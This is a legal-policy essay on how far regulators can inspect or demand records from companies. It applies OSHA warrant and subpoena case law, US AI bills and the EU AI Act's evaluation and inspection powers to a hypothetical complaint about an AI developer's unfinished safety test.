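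In February 2016, a worker at Mar-Jac's poultry plant in Georgia suffered severe burns while repairing an electrical panel with an uninsulated screwdriver. OSHA asked to inspect the whole plant. Mar-Jac admitted inspectors only to the accident site but gave them its injury logs for the previous three years. OSHA used those logs to apply for a warrant to look for many other hazards.

A magistrate issued the warrant, then recommended quashing it after hearing from the company, and the district judge quashed it. By the time of the appeal, the dispute concerned five kinds of hazard unrelated to the electrical accident. OSHA pointed to 25 muscle and joint injuries or illnesses as evidence of ergonomic hazards, and to 12 eye injuries as evidence of chemical and biological hazards. It also pointed to six injuries from moving equipment and seven slips, trips or falls in 2015. The plant had 1,112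 employees.

Steele found that this evidence did not create even a reasonable suspicion of violations, a lower standard than showing that violations are probable. The logs recorded injuries but rarely explained their causes. An entry such as "Sprain/Back/Concrete Steps" could describe a badly maintained staircase or an ordinary stumble. Under federal regulations, recording an injury does not mean that anyone broke a safety rule. The 25 ergonomic cases also involved different body parts and departments, so they revealed no pattern.

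Judge Jordan agreed with the result but called the case close. He thought a company's logs could support a reasonable suspicion if its injuries were well above the industry average. On that reasoning, Trinity's rate of 13.6 would be much better evidence for a second warrant than the raw counts at Mar-Jac. *Mar-Jac* is an unpublished opinion, which does not bind later courts even in the Eleventh Circuit, so its figures are only a guide to how much evidence might be too little.

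OSHA lost the inspection because it asked for too much. The district court had found enough evidence for a warrant covering electrical dangers, protective equipment, machine guarding and record-keeping, and had invited a narrower application, but OSHA appealed instead.

Inspectors do not always need a new warrant to act on something outside the complaint. A warrant may also cover hazards in plain view, meaning those they can see from places where they are entitled to be. *In re Anthony Marano Co* (2021), a case in the federal trial court for the Northern District of Illinois, involved a dispute between OSHA and a Chicago fruit and vegetable wholesaler. An employee had reported by telephone that a reversing forklift had struck a colleague on a loading dock. The warrant covered unsafe practices, areas and conditions relating to forklifts, plus any hazardous conditions in the inspector's plain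 view.

A clause like this lets an inspector respond to a blocked fire exit that she passes on the way to the dock, but it doesn't justify searching the rest of the building for one. OSHA's local forklift programme could widen inspections further, because it told inspectors on any visit to check for forklift violations if they saw forklifts in use, even if nobody appeared to be in danger.

### The Anthony Marano dispute and the cost of delay

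The Marano company claimed that the warrant was far broader than the complaint, but the magistrate judge disagreed. He conceded that the warrant was "not a model of clarity" but read it as covering loading docks where forklifts operated near workers. He thought OSHA could not have been more specific because it did not know which dock the accident had happened on.

The company appealed, but the Seventh Circuit never ruled on the warrant's scope. In *In re Establishment Inspection of Anthony Marano Company*, an October 2022 opinion by Judge Ripple, the court dismissed the appeal because the trial court had not finished with the case and still had to decide OSHA's request to hold the company in contempt for refusing entry. Ripple explained that a company can raise its objections in contempt proceedings, or it can admit the inspectors and challenge the warrant later if OSHA issues citations.

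The dispute then returned to Chicago, where the Northern District of Illinois had to consider whether a complaint about a March 2021 accident had become too old to justify an inspection (*In re Establishment Inspection of Anthony Marano Co*, 22 December 2022). OSHA had still not entered the building. There seems to have been no later ruling on the breadth of the warrant, so the case does not resolve the disagreement between the circuits.

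Delay can hurt complaint inspections in particular. As a court observed in *Federal Casting Division, Chromalloy American Corp. v. Donovan* (1981), the employer may well have corrected a specific hazard since the employee reported it, whereas selection under a neutral plan does not depend on any one hazard. Trinity's full inspection came 15 months after the complaint. In that time, an AI developer could replace a model or delete old cluster logs, and the evidence might be lost along with the problem. The Chicago court ordered Marano not to alter or destroy evidence while it considered the company's motion, and an AI regulator would probably need a similar order on the first day.

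### Malicious complaints and partial knowledge

Batchelder's concern about malicious complaints is reasonable. An employee who has just lost a promotion might exaggerate a hazard, and a company-wide inspection would give that employee considerable power over the employer. The disruption could be greater at an AI developer, because the same few specialists may have to explain every system to the inspectors. A rival could also encourage a complaint to try to delay a launch.

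Neither opinion in *Trinity* identified any sign that the complainant had acted in bad faith, and the narrow inspection led to citations. Limiting an inspection's scope reduces the damage a malicious complaint can do but does not prevent such complaints. OSHA's initial check that a complaint is reasonable also reduces the damage. An employee who resents an employer may still be right about a hazard such as faulty wiring.

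The argument for broader inspections is that employees may know only part of a problem. A worker beside a faulty ventilation duct, for example, may not know that the same system serves three other rooms. At Trinity, the broad inspection found violations that the narrow one had not, and an administrative judge upheld almost all of the resulting citations. Trinity chose not to attend the hearing, however, and nobody contested OSHA's account, which weakens this evidence. Trinity also had an unusually high injury rate, so we can't infer much about employers in general from its case.

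The second-warrant procedure largely addresses both concerns. A malicious complaint can lead only to a limited inspection unless officials find something themselves, and someone who complains honestly does not have to know everything at the outset. The procedure's weakness is that it depends on the first inspection being able to reveal a wider problem. If inspectors see only the faulty machine, they may have no evidence to support a second warrant.

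### Applying the cases to AI developers

Pell's reasoning about whether a hazard could spread or recur would apply well to AI, although the connections would rarely be physical. Suppose the evaluator reports that her company's testing software silently skips some of the hardest questions. The defect could affect all six models that the company tests with that software, even if their developers work in separate buildings. The complaint would resemble one about a shared ventilation system, so a judge might reasonably allow inspectors to check the software's results for every model.

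That would still not justify inspecting everything about those models. Martin's distinction between safety and health inspections suggests that a court could limit an inspection by subject as well as by place. A defect in testing software gives inspectors little reason to examine the company's defences against hackers or to copy the weights.

Her original complaint, that a manager signed off one unfinished test, is closer to a localised condition. The problem could have recurred if the same manager approved other tests under the same deadlines, but officials would need some evidence of that before a court following *Fall River* would let them look further. The evaluator may be able to provide it. Officials who receive complaints from AI staff should therefore ask which models share the software, people and approval process involved. These facts would help a court judge how far the problem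 could extend, as a floor plan does in a factory case, and the developer will not be there to supply them when officials apply for the warrant.

The plain view doctrine would work badly for computer records. Walls and distance limit what an inspector can see in a factory, but what she sees on a computer depends on her search terms and her account's permissions. A search for one test might return results from hundreds of tests. If a court copied the forklift warrant's wording into a warrant for a developer's records, a limited inspection could become a review of the entire archive.

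AI regulators also lack an equivalent of the national injury average. OSHA could compare Trinity with manufacturers across the country, but there are few large AI developers and no standard rate of incomplete tests. The small number of companies would make neutral selection easier, though, because a regulator could inspect every developer on a fixed cycle. If a complaint arrived shortly before a developer's turn, the regulator might rely on Martin's exception for sites already due for a full inspection.

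Cluster logs could be better evidence than injury logs. An injury log entry for a sprained back does not show the cause, but if a developer's safety framework requires a ten-hour test and the cluster log shows that the test ended after four hours, the log itself is evidence of a violation. Similar entries for other models would give officials the findings they need for a second warrant.

Officials would first have to see those entries. *Martin* let OSHA review all of Trinity's injury records because the law required the company to keep them for inspection. The quarterly summaries that California requires from AI developers leave out the underlying test data, so an inspector there might not get the same access. Under *Fall River*'s approach, she might be able to see only the log of the test in the complaint, and she would learn nothing from it about the other five models.

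## What American law lets officials demand from AI developers

American agencies can usually demand documents more widely than they can inspect premises, and on weaker evidence. An inspector whose warrant covers one test may see only that test's log, but her agency might still get the logs for the other five models without entering the building. Most of an AI developer's safety evidence is in files, so this power may matter more at an AI developer than it did at a foundry.

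### When courts enforce a demand for records

An administrative subpoena is an agency's written order to hand over records or give testimony. The agency can usually issue one without a judge's permission. If the company refuses, officials have to ask a court to enforce the subpoena, and the company can raise its objections there.

The Supreme Court set the modern standard for demanding records in *Oklahoma Press v. Walling* (1946), after newspaper publishers refused to give the Labor Department records of wages and hours. The Court held that officials could demand the records if Congress had authorised the investigation, the records were relevant to it, and the demand was not excessive. Officials did not have to show probable cause, meaning good reason to believe that the publishers had broken the law.

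Under *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), an agency may demand information if it has authority to make the inquiry, the demand is not too indefinite, and the information is reasonably relevant. It may do so on mere suspicion, or "just because it wants assurance" that nobody is breaking the law.

An agency therefore does not need an accusation to issue a subpoena. In a complaint inspection, the employee's accusation both justifies and limits the warrant. The limits on a subpoena come mainly from the agency's legal authority, which may be much broader than anything an employee has alleged.

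### The hard hats at Trinity Industries

That difference decided the Third Circuit's *Dole v. Trinity Industries* (1990). Trinity, the tank maker from the Ohio case, also repaired railway cars at a plant in Butler. In February 1989 an employee there complained that the company did not give hard hats or safety glasses to non-production staff who walked through the shop.

OSHA obtained a warrant to inspect those conditions and to read the injury records that the law required Trinity to keep, but Trinity did not honour it. Trinity later claimed it had been willing to let inspectors check the hats and glasses and see any related injury records, while OSHA said the company had refused everything. In March OSHA proposed a $3,000 penalty and served Trinity and two subsidiaries with subpoenas for the records.

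As in the Ohio case, inspectors following OSHA's handbook were to use these records to calculate the site's rate of lost-workday injuries, and to inspect the whole workplace if the rate was high enough. The district judge enforced the subpoenas only for records about the hazards in the complaint. He told the agency's lawyer, "You can put anything you want in your procedure manual," but he did not think the manual gave OSHA any authority.

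On appeal, the Third Circuit required only that the records be relevant to some inquiry that OSHA had legal authority to conduct. The court saw two separate inquiries, one into the hats and glasses and another into the company's overall safety record. The complaint had prompted the second inquiry but did not limit it. OSHA could have reviewed the injury records if nobody had complained, and the court saw no reason why a complaint should reduce that power.

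The judges did not regard this as a disguised company-wide inspection. If the injury rate turned out to be high and Trinity still refused entry, OSHA would need a warrant to inspect the rest of the plant. The Third Circuit keeps the two powers strictly separate, having held in *Kulp Foundry* (1982) that OSHA could obtain documents only by subpoena, not by warrant.

This reasoning would help with the unfinished test. California's Government Code lets the heads of state departments, including the Attorney General, issue investigative subpoenas, and the state's Supreme Court adopted a standard much like *Morton Salt*'s in *Brovelli v. Superior Court* (1961). SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its own safety framework for all of its frontier models. If the Attorney General investigated whether the developer was doing so, the logs of every test the framework requires would be relevant,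 not only those of the test the evaluator had complained about.

The demand would still need careful wording. A request for the start times, stop times and approvals of all dangerous-capability tests in the past year would probably be definite enough, whereas a request for "all safety records" would invite an objection. Asking about all the tests would also help to hide who had complained.

*Dole* may not extend this far, however. The court relied on the fact that employers had to keep the injury records specifically for OSHA's use. SB 53 requires developers to keep for five years the unredacted versions of documents they publish, but it contains no comparable duty for cluster logs. To put AI officials in OSHA's position, a legislature would need to list the logs that developers must keep and say that officials may read them.

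Subpoenas can also be slow. The Third Circuit ruled almost 16 months after the complaint, and even then only sent the case back for the lower court to enforce the subpoenas. Even if the law did not confine officials to the evaluator's complaint, they would still need her description of the records to know what to ask for.

### The right to object first

In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court limited when a statute can avoid the delay by letting officials demand records on the spot. A city ordinance made it a crime for hotels to refuse to show police their guest registers on demand. The Court struck it down, five to four, because a hotel owner had no opportunity to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand before facing a penalty.

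The Court did not think this would hamper the police much. Officers could issue a simple subpoena, most owners would comply, and officers who suspected tampering could guard the register until a hearing. An AI statute could similarly let officials order a developer to preserve its logs immediately, then give the developer a few days to challenge the demand for copies.

*Patel* left an exception for closely regulated industries, which officials can sometimes inspect without a warrant. The majority said the Court had recognised only four such industries: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and automobile junkyards. It refused to add hotels, although hotels need licences and must follow many rules. A company that only registers with New York and publishes a safety framework seems a weaker candidate for the exception than a hotel. If Congress made AI developers obtain a federal licence with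 detailed operating conditions, the government would have a better argument for inspecting them without a warrant.

### What the Federal Trade Commission can demand

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces federal consumer protection and competition law, which already applies to AI developers. The FTC can send a company a civil investigative demand, which resembles a subpoena and must state the conduct under investigation and the law that may apply. Section 6(b) of the FTC Act also lets the agency order companies to file reports for a general study, even if it suspects none of them of a violation. The demand in *Morton Salt* was an FTC order for reports.

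In January 2024 the FTC used section 6(b) to study the partnerships between large cloud companies and AI developers. It sent orders to Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI. The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* gave each company 45 days to answer under oath.

Some of the subjects were very wide. One item asked for documents about competitive conditions for any generative AI product, including the chips, training data and models behind it. But the FTC narrowed the search in several other ways:

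- **Seniority:** it asked for documents prepared by or for senior management, which it defined as the board, the chief officers and the most senior people responsible for areas such as security and product deployment.
- **Date:** the item on competition went back only to January 2022, though the default for the rest of the order was January 2017.
- **Quantity:** for some questions the FTC wanted only documents "sufficient to show" the answer, not every document on the subject.
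- **Custody:** a company had to produce what it held or controlled, but it did not have to collect records from separately incorporated subsidiaries.

In an investigation of the unfinished test, the seniority limit would suit officials who wanted to know whether executives had set impossible deadlines. But it would probably exclude the records of the test itself, because engineers and a middle manager hold them. The custody limit could exclude logs that only the owner of the rented cluster has. The order partly addressed this by requiring a company that lacked some information to name whoever held it within 14 days, so the FTC would know where to send its next demand.

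The FTC could also check each company's search, because a company that used keywords to exclude documents had to give the agency access to random samples of the excluded ones. An AI regulator could similarly let a developer decide which test logs fell within a request, then read a random sample of the rest to see whether the developer had left out anything important. That would expose far less than a copy of the whole archive.

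The FTC's authority is poorly suited to safety testing, however. If a developer told the public that it had completed a safety test when it had not, the statement might be deceptive and the FTC could investigate. If the developer said nothing about the test, the agency might have no case, even if the model were dangerous.

On 30 September 2026, Reuters reported that an FTC official had confirmed an industry-wide investigation of AI developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI. How much the FTC can demand will depend a good deal on the resolution that authorises its demands. In *FTC v. Texaco* (1977), the federal appeals court in Washington judged the relevance of the FTC's demands by the purpose stated in the agency's resolution. A resolution about safety claims in general could support demands about every model a developer has, but one about security breaches would not easily support demands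 about a test for biological risks.

### What the state AI laws open up

California's SB 53 requires large developers to report to officials but gives officials no right of inspection. Developers must send the state quarterly summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their frontier models. Because the duty covers "any" assessment, it applies across the company, so officials should hear about all six of the evaluator's models without needing a complaint. But they see only the company's summaries, so their access is broader but less detailed than a warrant for one test would give them.

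*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, describes an approach that trusts companies to design their own risk management and empowers government to verify their claims. SB 53 supports the trust much more than the verification. Officials can compare one company document with another, and an inconsistency may be revealing, but to see the underlying evidence they would have to use general investigative powers such as the Attorney General's subpoenas. The report concludes that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating developers.

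New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows much the same model. An office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee developers.

Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028. The developer hires a private auditor, who has the right to look through the company's systems. The state benefits from the auditor's findings, but its officials do not gain that right.

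Two other California bills concern private auditors. The 2025 drafts of SB 813 would have had the state approve private bodies to certify developers' safety practices. The 2025 version of AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to register with the state and given the public a way to report misconduct by auditors, but not by developers.

### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed federal proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security and two layers of private oversight. Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would have to hire an auditor every year to check whether they had complied with their safety frameworks. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending would also need a government-licensed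 verifier to judge whether the frameworks and safeguards were adequate.

| Who | What they could see | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Annual auditor | All materials, records, staff and systems "reasonably necessary" for the audit | The developer may require on-site reading and restrict notes and copies |
| Licensed verifier | The same kinds of access, unredacted, for assessments and continuous monitoring | Security rules must be narrowly tailored, and the verifier must report material limits on its access |
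| Under Secretary | Incident reports, risk summaries, audit reports, and verifiers' unredacted reports with supporting materials | No power to enter premises |
| US Attorney General | Redacted audit reports, and verifiers' unredacted reports with supporting materials | No power to enter premises |
| State attorneys general who opt in | Incident reports, risk summaries, redacted audit reports and verifiers' reports | No right to the supporting materials |

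The words "reasonably necessary" tie the scope of access to the auditor's task. That task is to check compliance with a framework that applies to every frontier model, so the access is company-wide from the start. An auditor who wanted the evaluation team's records for all six models would not need to show that something had gone wrong with each one.

Officials would mostly see what the private reviewers had collected. The Under Secretary could request the log of the unfinished test as supporting material if a verifier had copied it, but there might be no log to request if the verifier had relied on the manager's sign-off. The Under Secretary could then order an extra assessment "at any time", but only to validate earlier findings, check whether the developer had made recommended corrections, or monitor significant changes in risk.

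Under the enforcement clause, a very large developer that denied its verifier access would face a penalty of up to $1 million a day, but the clause does not list the duty to give officials the supporting materials. The omission may be a drafting error, because the clause does list a subsection that places no duty on developers. The Attorney General could still ask a court for an injunction, so refusing to hand over the materials would probably lead to a hearing much like the one over a subpoena.

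The FRONTIER Act would also stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers for risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. The ban expressly covers requirements to give auditors access to weights, training data, source code or test results. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Representative Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as targets. A state might argue that a law already in force is not "new", though the sponsors' explanation would count against that argument. States could keep enforcing general laws that do not single out AI developers, so they could still issue ordinary subpoenas over fraud.

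LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records that members introduced the bill on 23 July 2026 and the House sent it to two committees. By mid-November it had 11 co-sponsors from both parties, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), but neither source mentions a vote.

### Rival proposals

Senator Mark Warner's July 2026 bill would cover AI models that perform well, or could perform well after modification, at tasks that seriously threaten national security, the economy or public safety (Senator Warner's office, 2026). King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* explains that developers would have to hand over the weights, configuration files and software needed to run such a model. The National Security Agency would test the model, but the developer could release it without waiting for the results.

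With that access, officials could rerun the unfinished test themselves and perhaps discover a dangerous capability. They would not learn who had stopped the first test or whether the same manager had approved others, because the bill gives them access to the model but not to the company's records.

A later Warner proposal would have created an AI Safety Board with 45 days of access to models before release. A Republican senator's objection blocked it in September 2026, and Warner promised to keep pushing for it (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*).

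Under Anthropic's own draft bill, outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would regularly review each large developer and its models (Baker Botts, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill*, 2026). An evaluator that found an imminent risk of catastrophe would have 72 hours to tell the department. Developers could pay the evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. Private reviewers would therefore again have the routine access. The draft would also override some state laws on the same subjects.

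Officials would have little power to act on the reviewers' findings. Only a federal judge in Washington could suspend a model, and only if the Commerce Department requested it and there was an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. An unfinished test would almost never prove such a risk. It might show that nobody knows how large the risk is, which is a good reason to inspect but would not meet the draft's condition for a suspension. Anthropic calls the policies "sensible", but it would be subject to them, which is a reason to read the thresholds with some care.

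Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI, too, was pressing for mandatory national safety regulation. The groups campaigning for the AI Whistleblower Protection Act have focused more on the people who report problems than on what officials are allowed to see.

A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would give regulators the widest access. It would ban superintelligence and pause the most advanced development. Companies building advanced AI would need a federal charter and would have to open their systems, premises and staff fully to regulators, according to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026). The charter might help the government argue that AI had become a closely regulated industry. But courts have generally expected warrantless inspection schemes to limit inspectors' discretion, so "full access" with no further rules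 would be hard to defend.

### After the November elections

None of these proposals is law. A bipartisan group of senators discussed a duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Those talks had stalled by the end of September, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

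According to Lau and colleagues, Democrats will hold 56 of the 100 Senate seats and at least 259 House seats from January 2027. Bills from the old Congress will lapse, and President Trump can veto new ones. Some agreement still seems possible. In WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*, Democratic Senator John Hickenlooper lists strong third-party evaluation among his priorities, and Republican Senator Ted Cruz hopes for common ground on catastrophic risk.

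The new majorities can demand documents before they pass any legislation. A congressional committee can issue subpoenas for a legitimate legislative purpose and does not need to suspect a violation. Senator Ed Markey suggested after the election that Democrats would issue a large number of them. Committees are a poor substitute for inspectors, though, because they choose their subjects politically and their staff may not know how to read a cluster log.

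### Whether a complaint would lead to an inspection

No state or federal AI measure described here requires officials to inspect a developer because an employee has complained. The closest provision in the FRONTIER Act would let members of the public report critical safety incidents through a confidential channel. The Under Secretary would have to review developers' reports but only "may" review the public's, as in California. An unfinished test would not count as a critical safety incident, because the definition covers stolen or altered weights, actual harm, loss of control and certain kinds of deception by a model.

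A June 2026 discussion draft, which four of the later sponsors of the FRONTIER Act supported, contained both an audit requirement and a ban on retaliation against whistleblowers, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*. The FRONTIER Act, the July bill, kept the audits but dropped the ban. It could still help the evaluator indirectly, because it would make it a federal violation for a large developer to break its own framework, and the AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect people who report violations of federal law. If Congress passed both bills, she would no longer have to rely on proving a serious danger.

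Officials could also act on her complaint even if no clause mentions complaints. The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment to validate earlier findings, and a credible report that one test was incomplete would be a natural reason to do so. *Dole* supports this reading, since the court there saw nothing wrong with using a general power after an employee had complained. But the extra assessments would apply only to very large developers. At a smaller company, her complaint might have to wait for the next annual audit, and the auditor would have no obligation to hear about it.

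## What the European Union may inspect, and how its courts confine inspections

The European Union has already enacted much of what the American bills only propose. The AI Office can demand internal records from a developer and test its models, including their weights. It can also enter offices, copy files and question staff. But these powers come from separate rules for general-purpose AI models and for certain AI systems, and only the rules for systems let officials enter a building. A model is the trained network, and a system is a product built around one, such as a chatbot with an interface, instructions and filters.

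The evaluator's complaint about the unfinished test concerns a model. Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk, broadly those above the EU's compute threshold, to evaluate those models and assess and mitigate their risks. The AI Office would therefore have to pursue her complaint with its powers over models.

| | General-purpose AI models | AI systems within Article 75(1) |
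|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Articles 91 to 93 | Article 75a |
| Typical subject | A developer's tests and risk assessments | A chatbot that fails to tell users it is an AI |
| Records | Documentation, plus any other information necessary to assess compliance | Documents on request, plus files that inspectors copy on site |
| Technical access | Up to source code, weights and hosting infrastructure | Access to the system and explanations of it |
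| Entry to premises | None | Business premises in the Union |
| Order to preserve records | None | Yes |

### Records, evaluations and corrective measures for models

*Article 91* of the AI Act lets the European Commission, which includes the AI Office, ask a developer for the documentation that the Act already requires, which must describe how the developer trained and tested the model and what its evaluations found. The Commission may also ask for any other information it needs to assess compliance with the Act, which could include a cluster log or a manager's sign-off. Officials do not have to suspect a violation first, and in that respect the request is closer to an American subpoena than to a warrant.

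Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information and set a deadline, but the Commission chooses the purpose. If officials wrote that they wanted to check one test of one model, they would struggle to explain why they needed records about the other five. They could probably justify asking for the logs of all six if the stated purpose was to check whether the developer finishes the tests its managers approve.

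The developer then searches its own files and replies through its managers or lawyers. It might leave out the log showing that the test ended early, and officials who had never heard from the evaluator might not notice. The main deterrent is a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide yearly turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Article 101, as enacted in 2024, applies the same limit to refusals of information or access as to other violations, so the lower limit of 1 percent that Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* gives for such refusals appears to be a mistake.

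Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself after consulting the AI Board, which represents the member states. It can do so to assess compliance if the information it obtained under Article 91 is insufficient. It can also evaluate a model with systemic risk in order to investigate that risk at EU level, particularly after a qualified alert from the scientific panel.

Under these conditions, if the developer in the evaluator's case sent a complete log proving that the test had ended early, officials would have evidence of a violation but might no longer need an evaluation to assess compliance. To test the model themselves, they would then have to rely on the second ground and explain what serious risk the missing questions left unresolved.

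Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a developer to meet its documentation duties, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can require a developer to reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about one. If the developer offers commitments during talks, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. Lawfare compares this to the commitments procedure in EU competition law, in which a company offers remedies and the Commission makes no formal finding of infringement.

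The European Commission's Implementing Regulation 2026/1755, in force since 10 August 2026, lets officials use all these powers before they open formal proceedings that could lead to a fine. In urgent cases that risk serious damage, the Commission can also order interim measures at that stage, including keeping a model off the market. It has five years from a violation to impose a fine. Each request for information or model access restarts that period, up to a total of ten years, not counting time taken by a court case. An old complaint could therefore still lead to a fine if the logs had survived.

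### How deep an evaluation can go

Article 2 of the implementing regulation lists what the Commission may request in an evaluation, including source code, weights, access to the infrastructure that hosts the model, and permission to inspect and change the model's internal state while interacting with it. Officials' access may match that of any employee, and the wording does not make that an upper limit.

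The access must be appropriate to the evaluation's objectives, so requests could differ considerably. To repeat a biological weapons test, officials might need a version of the model without its safeguards, since the public version would refuse many of the questions. They could probably do this without holding a copy of the weights. They would have a better argument for access to the weights if they wanted to find out whether someone could retrain the model to reveal a hidden ability. To find out who stopped the original test, they would have to ask for records under Article 91, since neither kind of access would help.

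The Commission's decision must specify the technical means, components, conditions and time limit. It can also set a minimum connection speed, which is sensible because a capability test may involve thousands of questions and a developer could obstruct it with a slow connection. Developers must also remove other technical constraints that would materially impede the evaluation.

The rules restrict how many models officials may inspect much more than how closely they may inspect each one. Article 2 gives officials access to the necessary elements of "the general-purpose AI model concerned", so they could examine one model very closely without seeing the other five. They would need a separate justification for each additional model. The word "hosting" also suggests the computers that run a finished model. If the developer trains other models on the same cluster, permission to inspect the hosting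 arrangements would not obviously let officials examine those training jobs.

The Commission can appoint outside experts to carry out an evaluation. When judging their independence, it must consider any contracts they have had with the developer, or with any other developer, over at least the previous 12 months. Developers already pay some of the people who know how to test these models, which may limit the Commission's choice of suitable experts.

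### Entering premises to inspect AI systems

The power to enter premises comes from the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026. Under Article 75(1), the AI Office supervises an AI system if the same company or corporate group developed both the system and its underlying model. It also supervises systems that are part of a very large online platform or search engine. National authorities still supervise some systems in sectors that already have their own supervisors. The AI Office would usually supervise a developer's own chatbot, while a national authority would supervise a chatbot that a bank built on the same model.

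Article 75a gives the AI Office all the powers of a market surveillance authority over these systems (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 75a*). The Office needs reasonable grounds to suspect a violation before it opens a formal investigation, but it may use its powers earlier, on its own initiative or after a complaint under Article 85. Because those powers include unannounced inspections, the Office could apparently inspect a developer's premises after a complaint about a chatbot, before opening a formal investigation.

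During an inspection, officials may examine and copy records on any medium, ask staff for oral or written explanations, and seal rooms or files for as long as the inspection requires. They must tell the company the subject and purpose of the inspection, the possible fines, and its right to have the EU's Court of Justice review the decision. The article limits questions to matters relating to that subject and purpose. Its wording on documents is looser, allowing officials to examine anything relevant to "the execution of their tasks".

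The AI Office can also order a company to keep all the data and documents needed to assess compliance. Articles 91 to 93 contain no such power, even though the evaluator's case would depend on cluster logs that the developer could delete. The interim measures for models would be a poor substitute because they require an urgent risk of serious damage.

If a company obstructs an inspection, the national authority must help the AI Office, with police if necessary. Where national law requires a judge's authorisation, the AI Office must apply for it, and it may also apply as a precaution. The judge checks that the coercive measures are neither arbitrary nor excessive, given the subject of the inspection. She may ask why officials suspect an infringement, how serious it is and how the company was involved. But she may not decide whether the inspection is necessary or demand information from the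 AI Office's file. Only the Court of Justice can review whether the decision to inspect was lawful.

Under the amending law's recitals, the AI Office may not avoid these conditions by relying on a related general power of market surveillance authorities. The recitals explain the law's purpose but do not bind by themselves.

### Developers whose laboratories are abroad

Officials may enter only business premises "located in the Union". These include the Paris headquarters of the developer Mistral AI. They also include OpenAI's and Anthropic's offices in Dublin, but not their laboratories in San Francisco or any data centre in the United States.

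It is less clear whether officials in Dublin could read files stored in California. Article 75a lets them examine data "irrespective of the medium" it is stored on, but does not mention data stored in another country. A similar question arose after the Commission inspected the Polish and Dutch offices of Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security scanners, in April 2024 under the EU's foreign subsidies rules. The Commission demanded employees' mailboxes that the company kept on servers in China. That August, the president of the EU's General Court refused to suspend the demand. The ruling was interim and concerned a different law, but it suggests that a company may not be able to keep records from inspectors just by storing them abroad.

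Article 75a also allows remote inspections. Its limit to premises in the Union appears in the list of what officials may do on entry, so officials might be able to examine a chatbot online even if its developer had no European office.

A developer's location matters less for models, because the Act covers any developer that places a model on the EU market. Officials can send an Article 91 request to a developer in San Francisco and test its model remotely. If the developer refuses, they can't send police there, but they can impose a fine based on its worldwide turnover and restrict the model in Europe. For an evaluator who works in California, these powers would probably be more useful than the right to enter an office in Dublin.

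### Whether officials can enter to inspect training

Neither Articles 91 to 93 nor Article 75a lets officials enter a building to inspect the training of a model as such. Articles 91 to 93, as enacted in 2024, do not mention entry, and Article 75a concerns AI systems rather than models.

The AI Office could argue from the literal text that its power is wider. Article 75a refers to suspected non-compliance "with this Regulation" by the provider of a supervised system. A company that sells a chatbot and skips a required test of the underlying model would fit those words. But the same article confines the powers to the AI Office's tasks under Article 75(1), and the recitals describe those tasks as enforcing obligations "in relation to AI systems". The Act deals with models in a separate section that has its own powers. A court would probably prefer the narrower reading.

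An inspection of a system could still include some training material. Article 75a lets the AI Office use existing provisions on high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Those provisions cover the data used to train and test the system, and its source code if other checks are insufficient. But the duties for high-risk systems begin in December 2027 at the earliest, and the provisions would not give officials a general right to examine how a developer manages its training runs.

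### Roquette Frères and Nexans

The inspection powers listed in Article 75a closely follow those in EU competition law, under which the Commission has long inspected companies it suspects of forming cartels or abusing market power. A court interpreting Article 75a would probably turn to the competition cases, but this is an inference, since no court has yet ruled on whether they apply to the AI Act.

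The role of the national judge comes from *Roquette Frères* (2002). The Commission suspected a French starch and chemicals producer of taking part in a cartel, and a French judge authorised officials to enter its premises. France's Court of Cassation then asked the Court of Justice how closely the judge should have examined the Commission's reasons. The Court of Justice held that a national judge must make sure the measures are neither arbitrary nor disproportionate, and may ask for a detailed explanation of the suspicion. But the judge may not demand the evidence in the Commission's file or decide whether the inspection is needed. Article 75a repeats these rules almost word for word.

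An American magistrate usually sees sworn evidence before issuing a warrant, whereas a European judge may see only the Commission's account of its evidence. A company's main protection is therefore to challenge the inspection decision in the EU courts, often after the inspectors have left. Under *Roquette Frères*, if those courts annul the decision, the Commission may not use what it found to prove an infringement.

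The EU courts also require the Commission to define the subject of an inspection in its decision. In *Deutsche Bahn AG and Others v European Commission* (2013), the General Court explained that the Commission must say as precisely as possible what it is looking for and must have reasonable grounds for its suspicion. The Commission does not have to disclose all its information, classify the suspected infringement exactly or say when it took place.

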